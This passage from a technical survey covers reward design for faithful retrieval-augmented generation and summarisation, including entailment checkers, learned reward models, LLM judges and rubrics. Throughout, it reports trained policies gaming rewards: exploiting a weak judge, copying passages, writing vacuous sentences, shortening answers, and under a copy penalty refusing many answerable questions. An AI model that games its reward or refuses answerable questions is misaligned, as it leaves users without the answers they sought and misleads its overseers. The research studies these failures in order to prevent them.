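The researchers trained one version with a strong penalty (α = 0.2) and one with a weak penalty (α = 0.1). For comparison, they trained a supervised model on only the reference summaries that the checker accepted. Three people answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries per model. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

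| Training | Checker accepts | People: supported | People: salient | People: concise | ROUGE-L | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered references | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 36.2 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, strong penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 34.8 | 17.7 |
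| The reference summaries | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | – | – |

This is some of the best evidence that a faithfulness reward can work. With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that people judged fully supported doubled. The Q² score, which was not used in training, also rose from 41.1 to 54.8. Filtering the references with the same checker helped much less.

The checker accepted 94.7% of the final summaries, while people accepted only 56.6%. Most of this gap already existed with the supervised model. Between that model and the weak-penalty model, the checker's acceptance rate rose by 31 points and people's by 29, so the gap grew only from 37 to 38 points. The policy therefore gained its reward mainly by removing errors that the checker could detect, though it kept many that the checker missed.

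Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries from this model that a majority of raters had rejected. In 28 of them, the fault was a small addition, such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, though the article never mentioned a job. The checker had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it had memorised the same facts as the summariser, which would make it less likely to flag them as unsupported by the article.

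People also found the summaries made with the weaker penalty the most salient and concise. Their ratings therefore don't support the conclusion, suggested by the lower ROUGE-L score, that these summaries were more faithful but less informative. Part of the fall in ROUGE-L is probably harmless, because people found only 23.6% of the reference summaries fully supported. The two versions also used different sampling temperatures, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. In separate tests that varied the two settings, a weaker penalty still led to higher entailment scores, lower ROUGE scores and shorter summaries.

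The policy's summaries did lose detail, though. The researchers looked at 60 summaries for which the checker's verdict changed during training with the strong penalty, usually from rejection to acceptance. Twenty-seven had lost a detail such as a time, a place or a cause, and 13 had become vaguer, such as one in which astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of having "landed in Florida". Sixteen made a different claim about the event, and some summaries changed in more than one way. Leaving out Florida does little harm in a one-sentence news summary, but it would make the answer useless to a user who had asked where the astronauts landed. A summariser with only 220 million parameters went much further and cut its summaries to half the length of the references.

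### Rewarding sentences that their citations support

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, applied entailment to RAG itself. Their policy, LLaMA-2-7B, reads a question with five retrieved passages and writes an answer with numbered citations. It first learned the format from ChatGPT's answers. Training then used three rewards:

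- +0.2 for each item on a list of key facts that the answer contains, and −0.2 for each one that it misses,
- +0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages entail, and −0.2 for each other sentence, and
- +0.2 for each citation that helps to support its sentence, and −0.2 for each one that doesn't.

This reward tests whether the cited passages support the sentence, while RAG-RL's checks only whether the right passages are cited. It is given at the last token of the sentence or citation it scores, so a good sentence can be rewarded even in a bad answer. The researchers compared this with summing the rewards and giving the total at the end of the answer.

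They also tried a form of rejection sampling that generates several continuations after each sentence, keeps the best-scoring ones, and then trains the policy on the best complete answer. The table shows results, in per cent, for ELI5 and for ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Training | ASQA: key facts | ASQA: sentences supported | ELI5: key facts | ELI5: sentences supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
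| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 | 74.7 | 13.5 | 50.9 |
| LLaMA-2 after copying ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 12.0 | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward per answer | 34.3 | 75.8 | 11.5 | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, local rewards | 36.0 | 76.3 | 11.6 | 51.3 |
| Rejection sampling, local rewards | 40.1 | 76.7 | 11.7 | 58.8 |
| Rejection sampling, then reinforcement learning | 40.1 | 77.8 | 11.5 | 60.9 |

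The local rewards did at least as well as the single reward in most comparisons, but in reinforcement learning the gains were small, and rejection sampling contributed more. The same benchmark provided both the rewards and the measures of success, so the table shows that training made the checker's verdicts more favourable, and a policy that exploited the checker would also do well. On ExpertQA, whose questions the policy hadn't trained on, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but that measure is also automatic and very similar to the reward. FActScore hardly changed (83.5% to 83.8%).

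The researchers read 30 of the final answers themselves and sorted the citation errors they found. Judging by the percentages they report, there were 19 errors. Twelve were misreadings of the cited passages, six were irrelevant citations, and one attached a correct claim to the wrong passage number. Some of the irrelevant citations appeared when no retrieved passage was useful and the policy answered from memory.

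### Synthetic questions, with the checker kept for testing

Si and colleagues used a checker only to evaluate their method, CANOE. Their rewards, described earlier, depend on an answer key, but they encourage faithfulness because of how the researchers built the questions. For some questions, the passage states the answer directly. Others require up to four linked facts or include unrelated passages. In the counterfactual questions, the passage contradicts common knowledge, so the model can't answer correctly from memory.

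The researchers tested the models on news summaries, simplified texts and long answers to questions with retrieved passages. MiniCheck counted an output as faithful only if the source supported every statement in it. For Llama-3-8B, the average share of faithful outputs rose from 66.6% to 74.6%. Supervised training on the same synthetic questions lowered it to about 64%. When they replaced the counterfactual questions with ordinary ones, the trained model reached only 69.7%. GPT-4o's rating of the writing also improved, from 64.3 to 79.7.

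MiniCheck wasn't part of the reward, so its scores are better evidence than the citation scores in the previous experiment. The gain was smaller on long answers, the task closest to ordinary RAG, with faithful outputs rising from 58.5% to 64.9%. With the short-answer reward alone, the copying described earlier invalidated the MiniCheck score, and GPT-4o's rating fell to 23.5.

### Evidence or answer key

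Huang and colleagues also give the most direct comparison between rewarding agreement with an answer key and rewarding support from the evidence. They used rejection sampling to train separate models with all three rewards, with the key-facts reward alone, and with the two citation rewards alone.

| Rewards | ASQA: key facts | ASQA: sentences supported | ELI5: key facts | ELI5: sentences supported |
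|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| Key facts only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 13.6 | 41.1 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 11.2 | 62.9 |

Without the citation rewards, the share of supported sentences fell by 28 points on ASQA and 20 on ELI5, while the score on key facts rose by one or two points. Some of this fall may come from missing citations, because a sentence without a citation counts as unsupported even if it is true. Using the citation rewards alone barely lowered the key-fact scores on these two datasets. On QAMPARI, where the answer is a list of names, it lowered the share of correct items found from 17.5% to 12.6%, so a checker can't always replace the answer key.

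A perfect checker would also reject "Ada Lindqvist" when the Harrow Bridge passage doesn't name the designer, even though the name matches the answer key. The right verdict on "The passage does not name its designer" is less clear. This reply is true, but the passage doesn't state it, so an entailment model may well reject it. A developer who wants such replies has to handle them separately.

Claim checking can look only slightly better than text similarity at ranking finished answers. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a test based on 50 Wikipedia pages, in which ChatGPT answered each question once with the page and once without it. ROUGE-L and BERTScore picked the answer that people had judged more faithful in 90% of cases. RAGAS with GPT-4o reached 94% when ties counted as half, and the paper's own claim-based checker reached 99%. But this test is much easier than telling A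 from B, because an answer written from a page naturally shares more words with it.

RAGAS also gave the two answers equal scores in about 8% of cases, while ROUGE-L never did. A score based on the share of supported claims can take only a few values when the answer is short, so all the answers in a GRPO group can get the same score, which leaves the policy with no reward signal from that group. Using the checker's probabilities instead of a threshold breaks these ties, but it also rewards the policy for small differences in wording that happen to raise those probabilities.

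## Learned reward models and language-model judges

Even a perfect checker gives full marks to D, the empty answer. People who compare two answers can weigh support, relevance and completeness together, and reward models are meant to automate that judgement. The term covers three kinds of model. Some learn to predict an existing metric such as ROUGE. Others learn from preferences, which record which of two answers a person or a stronger model chose. The third kind is a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

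### Learning from pairs

Reward models that learn from a metric or from preferences usually train on pairs of answers, one of which has the label "better". The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns the scores s of the two answers into a probability:

P(the better answer wins) = σ(s_better − s_worse)

with σ as in DPO. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(s_better − s_worse)

Suppose the reward model scores answer A two points above the false answer B. The predicted probability that A is preferred is then 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the model scores B two points above A, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a single score doesn't show whether an answer is faithful. The labels also don't include reasons, so a reward model can learn the preference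 for length that Gao and colleagues described.

DPO's loss has the same form, with β log(π/π₀) as the score. Some researchers therefore use the probabilities of a DPO-trained language model as a reward, and call the model an implicit reward model.

### A model that imitates ROUGE

In *MaFeRw*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite a user's question before the search, not to write the answer. In one conversation, a user learns that aluminium is the third most abundant element in the Earth's crust, then asks "What's the atomic number?" The rewriter has to add "aluminium". Two other rewriters added "silicon", which had come up earlier, so the system replied that silicon's atomic number is 14, which is true but doesn't answer the user's question.

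A developer could train the rewriter by running the whole RAG system on every rewrite and scoring the final answer, but this took several days. MaFeRw runs the system only to prepare training data:

1. It collects three rewrites of each question: one from the dataset's reference rewrites, one from a T5 model trained to imitate them, and one obtained by sampling.
2. It runs each rewrite through the RAG system and computes the ROUGE score between the final answer and the reference answer.
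3. In each pair of rewrites, it labels the one with the higher ROUGE "better".
4. It trains another T5 model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Two more reward models learn from other metrics in the same way. One metric is the embedding similarity between the rewrite and the correct document. The other is the sum of (1/i) × the similarity between the reference answer and the document ranked i, which is higher when the most relevant documents come first. The fourth part of the reward, computed directly, is the ROUGE between the new rewrite and the reference rewrite. For QReCC, one of two conversation datasets, the weights were

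reward = 0.04 × document similarity + 0.01 × ranking + 0.35 × answer ROUGE + 0.60 × rewrite ROUGE

ROUGE therefore has 95% of the weight. In the results below, MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct document.

| Rewriter | QReCC, ROUGE-1 | QReCC, MRR | TopiOCQA, ROUGE-1 | TopiOCQA, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.98 | 0.473 | 20.76 | 0.266 |
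| Supervised T5 | 35.73 | 0.488 | 21.46 | 0.302 |
| MaFeRw | 37.05 | 0.503 | 23.97 | 0.380 |
| Reference rewrites | 39.73 | 0.565 | 24.72 | 0.400 |

MaFeRw improved both retrieval and the ROUGE scores of the answers. But on QReCC, training on rewrite ROUGE alone reached 36.88, so the three learned models added little. On TopiOCQA, the full reward did 0.83 points better than its best single component.

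Better searches should give the generator better evidence, but the experiment doesn't show whether the answers became more faithful, because they were scored only with ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR, which all measure similarity to a reference. The reward model predicts an answer's ROUGE score from the conversation and the rewrite alone, without the answer itself, so it can't measure whether the passages support that answer.

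A model trained to imitate a metric also adds its own errors to the metric's. The learned model agreed with ROUGE on 78% of test pairs from QReCC and 73% from TopiOCQA. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE matched people's choices only about 57% of the time. If the two sets of errors were independent, a model that agreed with such a metric 78% of the time would match people about 54% of the time (0.78 × 0.57 + 0.22 × 0.43). PrefBERT, described earlier, avoids ROUGE's errors by learning from quality ratings.

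### Preferences about RAG answers

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, trained a reward model to judge the answers themselves. They used web questions with retrieved passages, restaurant records from Yelp and BBC articles. For each item, two of 12 language models wrote a response, and OpenAI's o3-mini compared the two on

- hallucination,
- comprehensiveness,
- verbosity, and
- attribution, meaning whether the response refers to its sources (for web questions only).

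It then chose an overall winner, with instructions to give hallucination and comprehensiveness more weight. A judge that follows these criteria should rank A above B because B has the wrong year, and A above D because D leaves out everything the user asked for.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 35,000 such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. On new pairs, the resulting reward model agreed with o3-mini 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best of ten existing reward models. The comparison favours the new model because o3-mini labelled both its training pairs and the test pairs. People agreed with o3-mini on 81% of 300 pairs. If the reward model's disagreements with o3-mini are independent of people's, the reward model would agree with people about 71% of the time, but the paper doesn't report this figure.

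Each policy generated 16 responses to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Judge | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| o3-mini | 68.4 | 65.6 |
| People | 66.0 | not tested |

The human figure comes from 150 comparisons, so its margin of error is about eight points. Still, the three judges agree closely, and there is no sign of over-optimisation. The test applied little optimisation pressure, since choosing the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of only about 1.8 nats. The paper also reports only overall preferences, so judges may have preferred the trained models' answers partly because they were more complete or less wordy, and it is unclear how much less the models hallucinated.

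### Testing reward models on retrieved evidence

*RAG-RewardBench*, by Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), tests whether reward models can pick the better of two RAG responses. Four commercial models rated the responses, and the researchers discarded those on which the ratings disagreed, leaving 1,485 pairs. The best of 45 reward models, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, was right 78.3% of the time. It scored 68.1% on precise citation and 74.2% on refusing to answer when evidence is insufficient. Implicit reward models tended to do badly. Reward models with higher benchmark scores also did better at choosing among several answers to real RAG tasks.

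One part of the benchmark tests factual correctness more than faithfulness. The researchers added false documents written by GPT-4o, and the preferred response states the truth rather than repeating them. In *RAG-Reward*, by contrast, the judge's criteria favour the retrieved text over what the model learned in training. A developer who wants a faithfulness reward therefore has to check how a benchmark treats such conflicts, because a high score may mean that the reward model scores true answers above supported ones.

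Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* how much response length can interfere. They gave four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with several sets of ten passages. Half of the sets lacked the passage with the answer, and for these the labels always ranked a refusal above an attempted answer. For the other sets, the labels ranked an attempt above a refusal and broke ties by faithfulness, then correctness, then completeness.

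Training Ministral-8B on the resulting pairs with DPO raised its accuracy as a reward model only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Length was a confusing signal because refusals tend to be shorter than unsupported answers, while complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones. After the researchers rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, training raised accuracy to 81.8%. Adding general RAG pairs raised it to 84.9%.

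Some of this skill transferred to questions about US housing law, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model had chosen "Yes" almost every time. Franzone and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a question-answering model, so it is unknown whether such a model would learn to exploit them.

### A checklist of key facts

A judge that reads several long documents and gives an answer one overall score can be unreliable. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, broke the task into smaller ones. Their method, RioRAG, extracts short facts from each retrieved web page, merges duplicates into a checklist, and rewards the share of the checklist that an answer covers:

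s = (checklist facts in the answer) / (all checklist facts)

If the answer's length l exceeds a limit l₀, the reward shrinks to

s × exp(−k × ((l − l₀)/τ)^m)

where k, τ and m control how quickly it falls.

Suppose the Harrow Bridge checklist contains two facts, that the bridge opened in 1931 and that Ada Lindqvist designed it. Answers A and C each score 1, B scores 0.5 and D scores 0, so GRPO would give D the lowest advantage, −1.51. But an answer that states both facts and adds an invented record also scores 1, because the reward does not penalise unsupported claims.

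RioRAG trained a model with GRPO on 10,000 questions from ELI5, without using the human answers. On LongFact, a test that counts how many key facts an answer contains, the model reached a recall of 72.8%, compared with 62.8% for DPO and 49.6% for prompting with retrieved passages. Replacing the checklist reward with a single score from a 32-billion-parameter judge reduced recall to 54.7%. Building the checklist from whole pages, without first extracting facts, reduced it to 37.0%, which is worse than prompting alone.

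The answers also became more faithful according to RAGChecker, an automatic evaluation not used in training. They scored 58.2 for faithfulness, compared with 53.1 for DPO and 45.3 for prompting, even though the reward didn't penalise invented claims. Perhaps supported facts replaced unsupported ones in answers of limited length, but the experiment didn't test this.

Removing the length penalty made answers much longer and lowered recall on LongFact to 56.2%, but hardly changed the reward. The paper calls this reward hacking, although the extra length evidently earned little reward.

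### Rules plus a judge of grounding

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, combined a judge with rules that a program can check. Their method, CRAFT, is for questions that need several documents. The policy writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons with citations and then answers. The reward adds up four parts:

- **Format:** 1 if all the required sections appear in order, otherwise 0.
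- **Documents:** 1 if the list exactly matches the dataset's supporting documents, 0.5 if it matches partly, and 0 if no document matches.
- **Answer:** 1 for an exact match with the reference, otherwise 0.
- **Judge:** the average of four yes-or-no checks by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Does the reasoning follow the plan? Does it cite only the listed documents? Do those documents support its claims? Does the answer follow from it?

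The results for Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets show how much each part contributed. EM is exact match, and "faithful" is the share of outputs that the judge accepted as consistent overall. Both are percentages.

| Training | MuSiQue, EM | MuSiQue, faithful | HotpotQA, EM | HotpotQA, faithful | 2Wiki, EM | 2Wiki, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
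| Supervised | 31.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 83.4 | 62.7 | 79.0 |
| Rules only | 51.5 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 94.8 | 76.5 | 94.7 |
| Rules and judge | 53.1 | 83.9 | 64.1 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 96.8 |

The rules produced nearly all of the improvement. Across these and other output formats, the judge added between 1.5 and 2.3 points of faithfulness. This small gain is uncertain because the same model provided the reward and the final scores. The gain in exact match, also about two points, is better evidence that the judge helped, because exact match is scored without it.

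Part of the large rise also came from learning the format. On MuSiQue, the untrained model scored 76.5% for faithfulness when it wrote only reasoning and an answer, because the judge had fewer links to check. Full training raised the score in this simpler format to 83.2%, a gain of 6.6 points, compared with 25.4 in the full format.

Two annotators checked 500 outputs by hand and agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time on whether the cited documents supported the claims. The judge accepted 96% of the outputs that the annotators considered supported, but it also accepted 25 of the 108 that they considered unsupported. A policy could learn to produce more outputs like those 25, and this would not be visible in the reported faithfulness score.

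### Policies that exploit the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of exploitation by grading policies with judges that had not trained them. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

(weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

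In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel's models come from three companies, but GPT-5.4 and both training judges are from OpenAI.

Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. CRAFT's judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed on only 62% in medicine and 68% in science, and nearly all its errors gave undeserved credit. However, it had to grade a whole rubric in one call, and it did much better on CRAFT's four checks.

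Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge at a similar rate.

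The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three causes were almost the same for both models.

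They also found a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program computes

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same response without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The timing is more useful than the correlation, because any two curves that rise early in training will correlate.

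### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

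The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. During training, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. These are correlations from one run per setting, so they don't prove that the weights caused the decline.

The questions came without retrieved passages, so the study measured factual correctness, not faithfulness. Its lessons for groundedness rubrics are therefore predictions, though fairly safe ones. Under a criterion such as "gives the opening year and the designer", a judge might mistakenly pass B because it names the right designer. Separate criteria for the two facts would avoid this. The rubric also needs a criterion that penalises claims the passages don't support, with enough weight to offset the reward for adding more facts.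 RioRAG's checklist has no such criterion. CRAFT checks for support, but gives a single yes-or-no verdict for the whole chain of reasoning, so one unsupported claim is penalised as much as five.

Other work from 2026 tries to make exploitation easier to study or prevent. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to tailor its answers to one fixed list but can't add criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubrics before training begins.

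*ConTra* (2026) trains a model to write short introductions to passages so that a search engine can find the passages more easily. The reward for factual support stops increasing once the support score reaches 0.75, because a higher target would favour "safe, generic truisms". Above 0.75, the reward depends only on the introduction's length and how much it helps the search.

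## Copying the passages: a fault in the reward or a safe way to answer

The easiest way to write a sentence that a checker will accept is to copy it from the passages. Pham and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the reward goes up without the model getting any better at writing supported sentences of its own. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, treat copying as a remedy and train models to do more of it. Both groups find that copied text contains fewer errors, but they disagree about whether copying is a good way to avoid them.

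### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five consecutive words that also occurs in the passages. A sentence is copied if at least half of its words are copied, and authored otherwise. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given only the question, like D in the Harrow Bridge example.

Suppose an answer has n sentences and a share ρ of them are copied. The checker supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones, so the number of supported sentences is nρs_c + n(1 − ρ)s_a. Dividing by n gives the reward:

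R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences pass the checker more often than sentences the model writes itself, the expected reward rises linearly with the share of copied sentences. On ASQA, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that the untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. At these rates, the expected reward is 0.847 for an answer with no copied sentences, 0.903 for one that is half copied, and 0.958 for one that is entirely copied. To get from 0.847 to 0.958 without copying, the model would have to eliminate nearly three quarters of the sentences the checker rejects.

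In the hand-labelled RAGTruth answers, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of authored ones, so the gap isn't just a quirk of the checker. Rewording may not cause all the extra errors, though. When a model adds a claim from memory, the passages contain no sentence to copy, so the claim always counts as authored.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, provide more direct evidence from summarisation. They sorted training examples into four groups by how much of each reference summary came from its source, and trained a separate model on each group without targeting faithfulness. On news headlines, the model trained on the references with the least copying took 50% of its words from the source, and people judged its output faithful 72% of the time. The model trained on the references with the most copying took 87% of its words from the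 source, and people judged its output faithful 89% of the time.

Ladhak and colleagues therefore use these four models as a control. They say a method improves "effective faithfulness" only if it is more faithful than a control model that copies as much. Loss truncation, an earlier method that drops training examples the model finds very unlikely, raised faithfulness on the headlines from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of words taken from the source from 76.1% to 79.6%. Linear interpolation between the control models gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% at that level of copying, so the whole gain could have come from copying more.

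The trade-off isn't fixed, though. The researchers used human labels to identify the faithful headlines among those the four models had written, then picked the least copied of them. This gave 98% faithfulness, with 64% of the words taken from the source. A trained selector that worked without those labels chose headlines that copied much less than the ordinary model's (65% of words against 76%) and were about as faithful (84.2% against 83.3%).

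### What the reward did in training

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R and tested it on ASQA. In the table, "copied" is the share of words in copied runs, and "vacuous" is the share of supported authored sentences that the question alone would support. Exact match is the share of the dataset's short answers that appear in the output. All columns except the word count are percentages.

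| Training | Reward | Copied | Words | Vacuous | Refused | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

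After plain GRPO, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Answer length probably explains more of the fall in exact match than copying does. The models trained with DPO and with GRPO plus a KL penalty had the same exact match and similar answer lengths, although the DPO model copied far more.

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the copied share of words from the reward, with λ set to the model's own gap between s_c and s_a (0.071 here). It reduced copying, but the model then declined nearly two thirds of the questions. The model could reach a reward of 92.0 only because the checker accepted most of these refusals. Across all the models and test sets, 47% of the refusals after training with the copy penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

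In the last row, the two answers in each training pair copied almost equally, yet copying still rose. The checker also accepted authored sentences more often when they were close to the passages' wording. It accepted 91% of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 75% of the third that resembled one least. Training can therefore move a model towards the passages' wording even when the better and worse answers copy about equally.

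Copying is only one of several ways to exploit this reward. Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B copied just 4.6% of its words from the passages and ended up writing sentences like "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8%, while its exact match fell to 0.5%.

### Credit for sentences the model wrote itself

GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues use two answers to show why this is a problem. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied, so its reward is 1. The second has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. If the group contains only these two answers, their advantages are +1 and −1. The update therefore reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two supported sentences in the second answer. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward to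 1, so the model can also increase its reward by writing less.

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences instead of answers. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied or vacuous. Otherwise its credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln κ)

With κ = 0.5, the credit is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.68 at p = 0.8 and 1 at p = 1. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in all the sampled answers to that question:

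advantage = (credit − mean credit) / standard deviation of the credits

If the checker's verdicts are all fully certain and none of the authored sentences is vacuous, the four good sentences in the two-answer example get an advantage of +0.71, and the copied and unsupported ones get −1.41. A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence can't get a positive advantage, because it receives zero credit, the lowest possible.

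This reward also works well on the Harrow Bridge answers. Only A has a sentence that earns credit, so it gets +2.0, while every sentence in B, C and D gets −0.5. When the reward was the share of supported sentences, A, C and D all received the same positive advantage.

But the copy test can also reject a natural answer. If a user asks who designed the bridge, the obvious reply is "The Harrow Bridge was designed by Ada Lindqvist." Five of its eight words, "was designed by Ada Lindqvist", appear consecutively in the passage, so the sentence counts as copied and gets no more credit than a reply with an invented name. This fault matters most for short factual answers, because there are few good ways to word them.

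Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. They compared ASC with the KL and copy penalties and with a plain sentence reward, which also scores sentences separately but credits every supported one. The table averages the results over all models and test sets. "Errors" is the share of authored sentences that a held-out judge, Gemma-4-31B, rejected. A second held-out checker counted the supported authored sentences in each answer. Gemma-4-31B also compared whole answers, and the last column gives the win rate against the untrained model, with ties counted as half.

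| Training | Errors, % | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words, % | Refused, % | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 1.6 | 34.0 | 4.8 | – |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 9.0 | 1.4 | 35.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 9.1 | 1.5 | 15.1 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| Sentence reward | 8.3 | 1.6 | 39.0 | 5.5 | 49.5 |
| ASC | 8.8 | 2.3 | 23.9 | 1.1 | 51.0 |

All four methods reduced errors by about a third or more, and the plain sentence reward reduced them slightly more than ASC on average. ASC differed in that its models also wrote considerably more supported sentences of their own. The unsupported share of whole answers, including copied sentences, fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test set. Copying less could have raised that share, because copied sentences are among the least likely to be unsupported.

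Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found it smaller than Gemma's figures had shown. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators checked one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences and 24.8% of the ASC version's unsupported, a 25% reduction, compared with 38% in Gemma's figures for the same model and dataset. When the annotators compared whole answers, they preferred ASC's in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that could be chance. They also preferred ASC's answers to those from GRPO with a KL penalty, by 28 to 14.

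When only the copy test was removed from ASC, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words instead of 22%, and wrote 2.6 supported authored sentences per answer instead of 3.0. That is still more than the untrained model's 2.2, and the errors were no more frequent. Much of the benefit therefore came from the vacuity test and from comparing sentences with sentences. Whether the copy test is worth adding depends on whether readers mind the extra copying, but the comparisons of whole answers didn't include the version without it.

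The copy test also matches only exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A policy could learn to evade the test by changing every fourth word, but this didn't happen here. ASC's models wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained ones in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Refusals are a bigger weakness. ASC gives a refusal no credit if the checker marks it as vacuous or unsupported, and the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained ones had rightly declined. The judge preferred the refusals on those questions, giving ASC a win rate of only 32%. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for justified refusals. They didn't test models above 9 billion parameters, and they trained each competing method only once per model.

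### The case for copying more

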